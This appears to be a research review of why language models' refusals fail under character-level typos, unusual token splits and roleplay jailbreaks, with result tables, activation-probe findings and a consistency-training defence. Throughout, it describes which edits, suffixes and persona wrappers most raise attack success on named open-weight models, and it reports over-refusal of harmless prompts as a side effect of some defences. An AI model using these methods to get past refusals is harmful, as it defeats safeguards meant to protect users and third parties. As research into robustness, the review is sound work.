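Refusal training covers far fewer forms of text than general training, which includes typos, odd spacing and broken sentences. An edited request can therefore be easy for the model to understand and still look unlike anything it learned to refuse. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named this problem mismatched generalisation in 2023. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that a small safety dataset encourages overfitting, in which the model learns the surface patterns of its training examples instead of a general rule about harmful requests.

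*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) provides causal evidence for this account. The researchers gave adapted versions of Llama3-8B the same harmful requests in plain text and in transformed text with the same meaning. While a model answered a transformed request, they replaced some of its activations with those from the plain request, and attack success fell by 50 to 60 percentage points. The models could still refuse, but the transformed text only weakly triggered the activity that normally leads to a refusal.

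The meaning of a measured failure rate depends on how the tester chose the edit. Random edits are chosen without using the model's responses, so they show how often accidental changes or a low-effort attacker might cause a failure. A fixed edit makes the same small change to every request and usually exposes a quirk of one template or tokeniser. An optimised edit is found by a program that tries many changes against a particular model and keeps those that make compliance more likely, so the resulting failure rate is closer to the worst case.

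### Random edits in 2024

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, randomly edited harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 prompts in 45 categories, and tested them on 17 open-weight models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen, Mistral, Vicuna and Zephyr families. All of these models are now old.

The researchers compared two ways of adding noise to a request. One inserted a single string of random characters at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle. The other scattered character substitutions, insertions or deletions throughout. Both affected a number of characters equal to 5% of the request's length. The researchers made 25 random versions of each request. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so any difference between the replies came from the edits.

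A judge model decided whether each reply complied with the request. Because the judge made mistakes, the researchers labelled 1,220 sets of replies by hand and used them to set a threshold for each type of edit. A request edited by character substitution counted as successful if the judge marked at least three of the 25 replies as compliant. For character insertion or deletion, the threshold was two. The table gives the share of unedited requests that succeeded and how many percentage points each type of edit added.

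| Model | Unedited | Random string (average) | Character substitution | Character insertion | Character deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +4.6 | +13.6 | +12.4 | +14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +1.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +3.8 | +5.3 | +4.2 | +11.6 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.8 | +19.6 | +19.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +9.8 | +21.6 | +16.0 | +19.8 |
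| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +10.0 | +18.2 | +17.6 | +20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +17.6 | +20.9 | +20.4 | +19.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | +8.3 | +10.2 | +11.1 | +10.7 |

On every model, scattered edits weakened refusals more than a random string did, often two or three times as much. This is probably because scattered edits make the tokeniser break the request's words into fragments, whereas a random string adds new tokens beside the request and leaves most of its own tokens unchanged. When Vega and colleagues raised the edit rate to 10%, scattered edits tended to succeed more often, but longer random strings made little difference.

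Random edits weaken some models' refusals, but much of the gain in the table comes from repeated tries, because an edited request had 25 chances to succeed and an unedited one had only one. The researchers also sampled 25 replies to each unedited request with some randomness in the output (a temperature of 0.7). This alone raised Llama 3 8B's rate from 23.6% to 38.7%. Character edits then added only 2.5 points on average with the calibrated thresholds, or 12.5 points if a single compliant reply was enough. For Vicuna 7B, they added nothing under either rule.

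A system prompt that told the model to be safe partly helped. It cut Mistral 7B's rate on unedited requests from 65.3% to 29.6%, but character edits still added 23.1 points.

#### Model size, quantisation and adversarial training

Larger models tended to be safer, but not always. Averaged over all the edits, the success rate was 23.2 points lower for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 than for the 0.5-billion version, but only 10.3 points lower for the 7-billion version. The rate was 9.9 points higher for Phi 3 Medium than for the much smaller Phi 3 Mini. Models in a family can differ in their safety training as well as their size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

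Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision so it can run on cheaper hardware. With 8-bit weights and activations, attack success rates changed by less than five points. With 4-bit weights, most models became less safe. The success rate of edited requests against Llama 3 8B rose by 10.5 points on average, but that of unedited requests rose by only 1.1 points, so a test using only unedited requests would have missed nearly all of the change. The 4-bit Qwen 2 7B appeared to become safer, but Vega and colleagues suspect that its replies had simply got worse.

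Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data. The researchers tested a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained against optimised suffixes of 20 tokens. The training lowered attack success under random edits by 19.0 points on average, with a drop of 26.9 points for character substitution but only 9.8 for deletion. It also protected against random suffixes of at least 20 tokens, but was less effective against shorter ones. The model refused more harmless questions as the suffix grew longer, so it seems to have partly learned to refuse anything followed by gibberish.

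### Small fixed edits

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a space to the end of the chat template, after the marker that opens the model's turn, can make language models refuse fewer harmful requests, even though the user's request is unchanged. The team discovered this after adding the space by mistake in an unrelated experiment. On 100 harmful requests, the space raised the share of replies without a refusal from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B and from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B. Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 rose only to 3%.

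Lin and colleagues trace the effect to tokenisation. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a space rarely appears as a token by itself. In a sample of web text, the token after a lone space was usually a number. The extra space may therefore make the model more likely to start a numbered list, and a refusal is unlikely once a reply has begun that way.

The models' first tokens support this only in part. Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral switched to starting most replies with a number, but failure rates also rose for Falcon, ChatGLM, MPT and the original Llama, which did not make that switch. All the affected models showed a large shift in their predictions for the first token, whatever that token was.

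Training Vicuna on examples with an added space made it more resistant to that edit. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples with a space in front of each, its failure rate was 23%, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces. Adding punctuation marks instead of a space still caused failures. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't make this kind of edit, because it requires control over the template.

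*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) compared seven models under four families of character-level changes. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Hidden characters | Look-alike letters | Rearranged or broken words | Encoded text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 4 | 10 | 32 | 28 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28 | 26 | 66 | 40 | 40.0 |
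| Phi 3 3.8B | 52 | 42 | 44 | 94 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56 | 56 | 72 | 72 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84 | 80 | 70 | 78 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82 | 86 | 86 | 60 | 78.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 92 | 84 | 90 | 85.5 |

The gap between gpt-oss and Mistral is probably real, but the study gives no rates for unedited requests, so it can't show how much the edits contributed to any model's rate. Mistral 7B complied with 65.3% of the clean requests that Vega and colleagues used, so it may have complied with many of the requests here without the edits. The 2,800 or so attempts came from only ten base requests, and the scoring relied largely on keywords. Sarabamoun's confidence intervals are only about seven points wide, roughly what 400 independent attempts per model would give. Variants of the same ten requests are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The order of the models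 in the middle of the table could easily change with a different set of requests.

### The same text, split differently

Retokenisation leaves every character in place, so it can be used to test whether unfamiliar tokens alone can weaken refusals. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) showed on three models that searching over alternative splits could get past refusals about as well as established attacks. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) investigated why this happens and how to train against it.

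Robustness of Open-Weight Language Models to Token Edits and Roleplay Jailbreaks first tests the smallest possible change, splitting one token in two. It measures how each of the 526 possible splits in 20 sentences affects the probability that the base version of OLMo-2-7B assigns to a set continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. A few had very large effects, such as splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Averages over random splits hide such cases, but a search can find them.

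The refusal tests used 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and Llama Guard classified the replies as safe or unsafe. When the requests were split into tokens the normal way, the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe replies. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens produced unsafe replies in 22.8% of attempts, and a search for the most effective split raised this to 40.0%. The same search raised the rate from 1.0% to 32.0% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.0% to 38.5% on Gemma-3-4B.

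An earlier version of the study put the OLMo figure at 56.5%. The researchers found that their test code had left out the marker for the assistant's turn and a line break in the template. Correcting these errors lowered the headline result by 16.5 points.

#### What happens to the refusal signal

Wolf and colleagues next trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They trained both on text split into tokens the normal way, then applied them without retraining to 63 harmful requests split in other ways.

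| Probe | Normal split | Random splits of equal depth | Splits found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the request as harmful | 100% | 60.3% | 31.7% |
| Identifies the topic | 76.2% | 57.1% | 58.7% |

Random splits weakened both the harmfulness signal and the topic signal. Splits chosen by the search weakened the harmfulness signal much further but did no extra damage to the topic signal. Probe accuracy on topic stayed well above 35%, the score from always guessing the most common topic. This is a clear case of mismatched generalisation, since the activations still encode the request's topic but no longer reliably mark the request as something to refuse.

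To test whether the missing signal caused the failures, the researchers took 80 requests whose searched splits had produced unsafe replies and added the refusal direction back into the activations. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and the unsafe rate fell to 5.0%. Adding a random direction of the same length left the unsafe rate at 92.5%. The model therefore still had a working refusal mechanism, as in the Llama3-8B experiment, but the odd tokens had not activated it. The probe and steering results come only from OLMo-2-7B.

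Retokenisation has limited use as an attack because the attacker must control the token numbers that the model receives. This is possible with downloaded weights or through the few hosted services that accept token numbers, but someone with the weights can usually remove the refusal direction instead. The experiment matters more as evidence of how typos, which also change the tokens, affect refusals.

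### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues' remedy, consistency training, teaches a model to treat every split of a prompt as it already treats the normal one. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that will learn. The frozen copy reads the prompt with its normal split. The other reads the same prompt in the normal split and in eight random ones, and the training penalises any difference between its behaviour and the frozen copy's. To save computation, only the normal split and the two random splits with the largest differences count:

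loss = (*d*₀ + *d*₍₁₎ + *d*₍₂₎) / 3

Here *d*₀ is the difference on the normal split, and *d*₍₁₎ and *d*₍₂₎ are the two largest differences among the eight random splits. The *d*₀ term discourages changes in how the model handles ordinary text.

The researchers measured the difference in several ways. The output version compares the two copies' predictions for each token of a reply that the frozen copy wrote:

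*d* = Σⱼ KL(frozen copy's prediction for token *j* ‖ learning copy's prediction for token *j*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The activation version instead compares the copies' internal states at the end of the prompt, averaged over layers:

*d* = ‖*h′* − *h*‖² / ‖*h*‖²

where *h* is the frozen copy's activation on the normal split and *h′* is the learning copy's. Neither version needs anyone to write refusals or label requests as harmful, because the target is the model's own normal behaviour.

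Training uses unusual token splits only in the prompts. How a prompt is split carries no information about the right reply, so these splits don't change what an ideal model would learn. Splitting the replies as well would teach the model to write in unusual tokens. In one comparison model trained that way, 92% of the tokens it produced were unusual.

The table below shows the results for OLMo-2-7B in percent. The last column is the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

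| Training | Attack success, greedy | Attack success, sampled | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 45.8 | 6.5 |
| Own replies, normal splits only | 32.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Shallow splits of prompts and replies | 20.5 | 33.6 | 10.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning on deep splits of prompts | 2.0 | 6.2 | 23.5 |
| Consistency training, outputs | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Consistency training, activations | 3.8 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

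The search started from scratch against each trained model, so the low figures reflect resistance to new attacks, not just the failure of old ones. The second row shows that extra training alone had little effect.

#### Why shallow variation is not enough

The random splits in consistency training multiplied the number of tokens by 3.62 on average. When the researchers used the output version with a gentler sampler, which multiplied it by only 1.28, attack success was 16.5% instead of 2.0%. The likely reason is that training on text with only a few split words does not prepare the model to stay consistent when most words are split, and an attack search can find such heavy splits. In an earlier run, the splits found by the search multiplied the token count by about 2.7.

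The training mix also has to include harmful requests. Training on harmless prompts alone still left attack success at 31.5%, even though it removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for odd and normal splits of harmful requests. The remaining distance evidently included the part that affects refusal. After training on harmful prompts alone, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

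Extra splits also could not replace a variety of prompts in the output version. When the researchers cut the prompts for Llama-3.2-3B to one eighth and made up the difference with more splits of each, attack success under sampling was 20.6%, compared with 2.2% for the full set. The activation version was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

#### From odd splits to wrong letters

The training also protected against random typos, although it included none. Eight random character substitutions in each harmful request raised the untrained OLMo model's unsafe rate from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training, the rate with these typos was 0% for the output version and 1.0% for the activation version. This result supports a suggestion by Zheng and colleagues that models treat oddly split text as misspelled. Harmful prompts were again essential to the training, since the model trained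 only on harmless prompts had an unsafe rate of 26.5%.

With the output version, refusals of ordinary instructions with the same number of typos did not change, so blanket refusal doesn't seem to explain the gain. However, refusals of misspelled XSTest prompts rose by 6.4 points. The keyword matcher that counted these refusals missed 7% to 30.5% of them, depending on the model, so small differences are unreliable.

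Carefully chosen substitutions gave different results. Wolf and colleagues ran Charmer, which searches for up to 20 damaging character changes, and BEAST, which searches for a suffix. The table gives attack success in percent under greedy decoding.

| Model | Training | Chosen substitutions | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 50.0 | 65.5 |
| | Outputs | 41.6 | 81.6 |
| | Activations | 46.7 | 45.5 |
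| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| | Outputs | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| | Activations | 36.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| | Outputs | 3.5 | 73.5 |
| | Activations | 15.5 | 24.5 |

On OLMo-2-7B, the training almost eliminated failures under random substitutions but barely reduced failures under chosen substitutions. The output version of the training even made the suffix attack more successful on two of the three models.

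#### What the training costs

Consistency training left OLMo-2-7B's rate of refusing harmless XSTest prompts close to its original 6.5%, though the rate differed by a factor of two to three between training runs. On Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 6% to 19% with the output version of the training and to 11% with the activation version. On Gemma-3-4B, it fell slightly, but the figure for the activation version is unreliable because 29% of that model's replies were nonsense.

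All the trained models also lost some general ability. With the output version, OLMo-2-7B's scores fell by three to five points on tests of knowledge, school maths and following instructions, while the two smaller models lost more than 20 points on following instructions. With the activation version, Gemma-3-4B's maths score fell by 54 points. The smaller models' losses are too large for most uses, so the method looks practical only for OLMo-2-7B, the largest of the three.

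### Which edits researchers have tested on refusals

The evidence is strongest for substitution. Vega and colleagues tested random character substitutions on many models, and Wolf and colleagues tested both random and optimised ones, with controls on harmless prompts. Researchers have also studied insertion closely, mostly using random strings, scattered characters and optimised suffixes. They have done much less work on inserting ordinary words into the middle of a harmful request.

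There is little direct evidence on deletion, and it comes mainly from the 2024 study, which removed single characters. In the calibrated results, deletion was the most effective character edit on five of the eight models. However, deletion needed only two compliant replies out of 25 to count as a success, while substitution needed three. When one reply was enough for either, substitution was the most effective on seven of the eight. The study shows that missing letters can weaken refusals about as much as wrong ones, but it doesn't establish which weakens them more.

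Evidence on missing words or whole tokens is weaker still. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) reports that harmful intent often survived the removal of ten "toxic" words and that the model still produced harmful instructions. The deletions were made to vary the training data for a defence, not to compare refusals before and after under controlled conditions. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies harmful prompts that break off unfinished, which is similar to deleting only the end of a text. Safety training on three types of incomplete prompt left the model more vulnerable to most of the other types. This fits the general pattern of narrow safety training, but it doesn't show what happens when a word is missing from the middle of a request.

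The results on ordinary tasks can't fill this gap, because Tao and colleagues' finding about missing words concerns text prediction, not refusals. Deleting a word may also make a harmful request harmless, in which case the model is right to answer.

### When the model neither refuses nor helps

A test that checks only for refusal phrases counts some harmless responses to edited prompts as successful attacks. For example, if a typo changes "lock" to "sock" in a question about how to pick a lock, a model that would have refused the original question may give advice on choosing socks, which reveals nothing about locks. Heavier edits can lead to a request for clarification, an answer to an unrelated question, or gibberish, and the test counts these as successful attacks too.

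Lin and colleagues found that other characters were more likely than the space to produce gibberish that was not truly harmful. Wolf and colleagues hand-labelled 56 replies that Llama Guard had marked unsafe, all from before they corrected the template. Of these, 39 gave harmful help, nine answered something other than the request, seven were refusals and one was nonsense.

Some of the fine-tuned models gave nonsense replies more often. Llama Guard judged 73% of these replies unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful. The table above leaves them out. Including them would have raised the suffix attack's success rate on Gemma-3-4B with activation training from 24.5% to 64.0%.

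The opposite mistake is to credit a model with good judgement when it refuses whatever it can't read. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examined eleven papers on attacks that transform a prompt and two benchmarks of over-refusal. The attack papers transformed harmful requests and the benchmarks used harmless requests in plain text, so neither group tested harmless requests in transformed text. The models the study tested looked nearly alike on transformed harmful requests.

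Making the same edits to harmless requests helps with both mistakes, because it shows whether the model can still understand and answer the edited text. When Wolf and colleagues made eight random substitutions in harmless prompts, the word overlap between the models' answers and their reference answers fell by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without consistency training. Word overlap is only a rough measure of damage, because an answer can be worded differently and still be useful. But the drop suggests that, among the 19.5% of misspelled harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply, some got a worse answer than the same model could have given to clean text.

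## How roleplay changes what a model will answer

Unlike token edits, which damage the request itself, a roleplay jailbreak usually leaves the request readable and changes the text around it, so misreading the request doesn't fully explain why a model answers.

### The forms of roleplay

The simplest roleplay jailbreak gives the model a character to play, usually one who would never refuse, as the DAN prompts did. A user can put the character in an ordinary message or in the system prompt, which anyone running a downloaded model can write. This choice can greatly affect how often the jailbreak works. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried one popular villain character on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. It never worked as a user message but succeeded on 53% of the requests as a system prompt.

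A fictional frame places the request inside a story, a game or an invented professional exercise. The model may then write as a narrator or analyst instead of a character. DeepInception, an attack from 2023, nests one story inside another. Its reported success varies with the judge used to score the responses.

Some users build the fiction over several turns, starting with a harmless scene and moving towards the request. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models with both single prompts and conversations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* lists role-play among the strategies that worked over several turns. But persistence alone can also weaken refusals. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) used a second model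 as a persistent adversarial user to test three open-weight models. Between 85% and 100% of replies were safe on the first turn, 38% to 61% by depth 11, and 15% to 44% by depth 101. They used only two harmful prompts and did not study roleplay in particular. A test of long roleplay therefore needs a control conversation of the same length without roleplay.

Other attacks use a language model to write the roleplay. Rusheb Shah and colleagues automated persona writing in 2023, and GUARD, from 2024, uses several models together to write a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from Shah's data. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without a persona. The judge model's labels matched a human's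 on 91.6% of 200 replies, so judging errors can't explain a gap this large.

### Two explanations from 2023

Besides mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives as a reason why safety training fails. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives as an example a prompt that claims the request is for research or education.

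Wei and colleagues classify character roleplay mainly under competing objectives. A typical prompt gives detailed instructions for playing the part and often dictates how the reply should begin. The model has been trained to follow instructions that look harmless and to produce likely continuations, and an abrupt refusal would be unlikely once a reply has begun in character. Both habits conflict with its training to refuse.

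The researchers tested this by changing the instructions while keeping the form of the prompt. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal made GPT-4 comply with 25% of the 32 requests, while reversing those rules made it comply with none. An agreeable opening line succeeded on 22%, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. The content of the instructions evidently mattered, not just the extra text. However, these were closed models, so the researchers could not look inside them to see whether two objectives were competing.

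A widely shared character prompt succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on none with Claude v1.3. Claude also refused a harmless control question in the same prompt, so training against this form of attack had apparently taught it to reject the prompt rather than the harmful request. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks still got an answer from Claude.

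Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a hypothesis. Researchers can test part of this hypothesis on open-weight models by examining their activations. If roleplay hides the harm from the model, as unusual tokens seem to do, its activations should no longer distinguish the harmful request from a harmless one. They should still differ between the two requests if the model detects the harm and answers anyway.

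### Where the refusal gets lost

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested how roleplay changes refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, and put both into four roleplay wrappers. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and benchmark, but only between 0% and 10.4% when averaged over the four wrappers.

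For each model they then compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Let *r* be the difference between the two averages without roleplay, and δ the difference with roleplay. The share of the original difference that survives is:

share = (δ · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

If *r* is (2, 0) and δ is (1.5, 0.8), the share is 3/4, or 0.75. A value near 1 means the model still separates harmful from harmless requests along the original direction about as strongly as before, and a value near 0 means it barely separates them along that direction.

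The researchers measured the share at two places, the tokens of the request and the template tokens just before the reply. These are the results for the later layers of three models, on requests from AdvBench:

| | At the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

The most important comparison is in the last column. When processing the request, the models separated harmful from harmless about as well with roleplay as without it. By the start of the reply, most of that separation was gone, and more of it was lost when the model answered than when it refused.

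Unusual token splits had a different effect, as Wolf and colleagues' probe often failed to classify the split requests as harmful. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that unusual splits make harm harder for a model to detect early on, whereas roleplay interferes later, between detection and refusal.

This counts against the idea that roleplay works by disguising the request, and it fits the competing objectives explanation well. Mismatched generalisation is still possible, because safety training may have included too few fictional settings for the model to learn to refuse in them. In that case, too, the harm would be detectable at the request but the refusal would be weak at the reply. The two explanations may describe the same failure in different ways.

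Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations just before the reply. Restoring the missing difference brought back refusal in up to 100% of cases, and removing it from plain requests stopped refusal in up to 96.8%. These are best cases because the researchers measured the edits on the same requests they used to find them. The wrapped prompts also lacked a short default system prompt that the plain ones had, which is a confounder. Gemma showed the same pattern, however, and its two conditions matched because its template allows no system prompt.

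#### Which part of the wrapper does the work

The researchers divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They then tested all eight combinations. On average across the models, benchmarks and wrappers, harmful compliance rose as follows:

| Part added | Already present | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Scenario | 53.7 |
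| Scenario | Instructions | 38.4 |
| Persona | Scenario and instructions | 12.4 |

The instructions had a large effect, as the competing-objectives explanation would predict. The persona's small effect is harder to interpret because compliance was already high when the researchers added the persona, which left less room for an increase. The four wrappers also imitated professional settings, such as a military or historical analysis, and a more theatrical persona, such as a flamboyant villain, might have a larger effect.

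### Whether the character matters

A chat model also has a default character, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. Lu and colleagues measured how far other roles move a model from that default. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles and as itself, then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

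One experiment tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harm. Each conversation opened with a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful question on the second turn. The experiment combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Replies close to the assistant were very rarely harmful. The role itself explains some of the remaining variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

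#### A small test of Mistral models

An informal test published as a forum post in 2026 suggests that the model's developer can matter as much as the character it plays. The test compared six recent models from the French company Mistral, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to Mistral Medium 3.5, with Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-4.1-8B, Gemma-4-26B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. It used 30 of the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose automatic grader scores the harm in each reply from 0 to 1. The roleplay prompts all used the same template, which told the model to answer as a well-known hero, villain or morally mixed character.

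Without a persona, the newest Mistral models, Small 2603 and Medium 3.5, refused 93% to 97% of the requests and had harm scores of 0.03 to 0.04. The older Ministral 8B refused 77% and scored 0.17. With a persona, every Mistral model scored between 0.45 and 0.51, while the other developers' models averaged about 0.04. Villain personas raised harm scores the most, but hero personas usually raised them too.

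Thirty requests are too few to rank the Mistral models, and the author calls the study small and purely observational. A different wrapper might have affected the other models more. In Lu and colleagues' test, personas written to fit particular harmful requests worked most of the time on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The forum result is still hard to dismiss, because the gap between Mistral and the rest was wide and the author read a sample of the high-scoring replies to check that they contained real help. It also shows how a developer can improve a model's refusals of plain requests while the model still answers the same requests in roleplay.

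### Ordinary personalities and fixed attacks

A role can also affect a model's answers when it isn't part of the attack. Park and colleagues prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful AdvBench requests using AutoDAN, PAIR and LAA. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request over several rounds. LAA uses the target model's token probabilities to search for text that makes compliance likely. The researchers prepared every jailbreak without a personality description, then added one of five as the system prompt.

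The descriptions came from the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None mentions harmful requests, although the agreeableness description mentions morality and the conscientiousness description mentions caution. The models used greedy decoding. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts on 92 of 100 sampled replies.

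Each cell below gives the success rate in percent with no personality, followed by the range across the five.

| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4 (0–8) | 2 (10–58) | 16 (16–18) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 (0–14) | 14 (6–38) | 0 (0–10) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 (4–6) | 88 (72–84) | 0 (0–0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (2–12) | 90 (38–86) | 54 (2–58) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 (12–18) | 92 (90–96) | 86 (76–90) |
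| Mistral-7B | 16 (12–26) | 98 (92–100) | 8 (8–20) |
| Vicuna-7B | 36 (26–40) | 96 (94–98) | 82 (82–86) |

In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than no personality. This count overstates how general the effect is, because it compares the highest of five results with a single baseline, and many of the differences amount to only a few requests, each worth two percentage points. The large shifts are concentrated in the Llama models, where LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% and AutoDAN's on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%.

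#### No trait is safe in itself

Conscientiousness produced the rise to 58%, but on the same model it lowered PAIR's success from 4% to 2% and left AutoDAN's at 16%. Agreeableness, whose description stresses doing the right thing, produced the fall to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised LAA's success on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 10% and PAIR's on Llama-3-8B from 0% to 6%. A developer therefore could not make a model safe by choosing a virtuous personality for it.

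The differences between traits are more than random noise, though. For LAA on Llama-2-13B, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each trait description. Average success rates ranged from 46.8% for openness to 18.4% for agreeableness, and the traits ranked in the same order as with the original descriptions. Trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in success rate across paraphrases. A trait can therefore have a fairly stable effect in one combination of model and attack and the opposite effect in another. Exact wording still mattered, since every trait's average was 6 to 17 percentage points above the rate for its original description.

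Personality also affects how stable a success rate is. LAA succeeded on 88% of requests with Llama-3-8B and 90% with Llama-3.1-8B when neither had a personality, so the two look almost the same. Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator to show the difference:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rate across the six conditions)

A model whose rate never changes scores 1 when rates are written as fractions. Llama-3-8B scores 0.881 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.621. The indicator measures consistency, not safety, so a model that always complies also scores 1.

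#### How far the result extends

The rise on Llama-2-7B also appeared on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, where LAA succeeded on 1.5% with no personality and 53.9% with conscientiousness. There was no rise on MaliciousInstruct or JailbreakBench, where the success rate was 0% under every personality. Park and colleagues scored those two collections with a keyword match, which tends to overcount successes and so probably doesn't explain the zeros. The protective effect of extraversion on Llama-3.1-8B was more consistent, with LAA's success rate falling from 90% to 38% on AdvBench, from 97% to 69% on MaliciousInstruct and from 90% to 60% on JailbreakBench.

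Greedy decoding also widened the gaps between personalities under LAA. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the rate for Llama-2-7B without a personality from 2% to 20% and narrowed the gaps, whereas under AutoDAN the higher temperature widened them.

#### Roles that users share

Few people give a chatbot a personality profile, but many give it a job. Park and colleagues randomly chose 15 role prompts from a public collection, after filtering out unsuitable ones, and ran LAA on the two Llama 2 models. These are some of the success rates in percent:

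| Role in the system prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 |
| Creative writing coach | 86 | 48 |
| Data analyst | 74 | 12 |
| Frontend developer | 68 | 6 |
| Philosophy tutor | 24 | 64 |
| Performance engineer | 20 | 4 |
| Executive assistant | 10 | 38 |

All 15 roles raised the rate on the smaller model. On the larger one, 11 raised it, three lowered it and one made no difference. Creative roles tended to be riskier than technical ones on the larger model, but a data analyst was among the riskiest roles for the smaller model. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model would need to test refusals with its own system prompt in place, since neither the model's default behavior nor the role's job title reliably predicts them.

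#### Position along the refusal direction

Park and colleagues then asked whether the activations could predict these shifts. They trained a simple classifier on the activation at the last token before the reply to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifier gives a direction that is related to refusal but not necessarily the same as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.

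On Llama-2-13B, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 97% of the time. The average position of each personality's activations along the direction correlated with its success rate at 0.94, but this figure comes from at most six conditions, so it is much less precise than it looks. When the researchers applied the same direction to the 15 shared roles, the correlation was 0.61, which suggests that part of what the classifier learned was specific to the personality prompts. They did not test whether moving the activations along the direction changed the outcomes, so the experiment is evidence that the direction predicts success, but not that it causes it.

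### Fiction and style without a character

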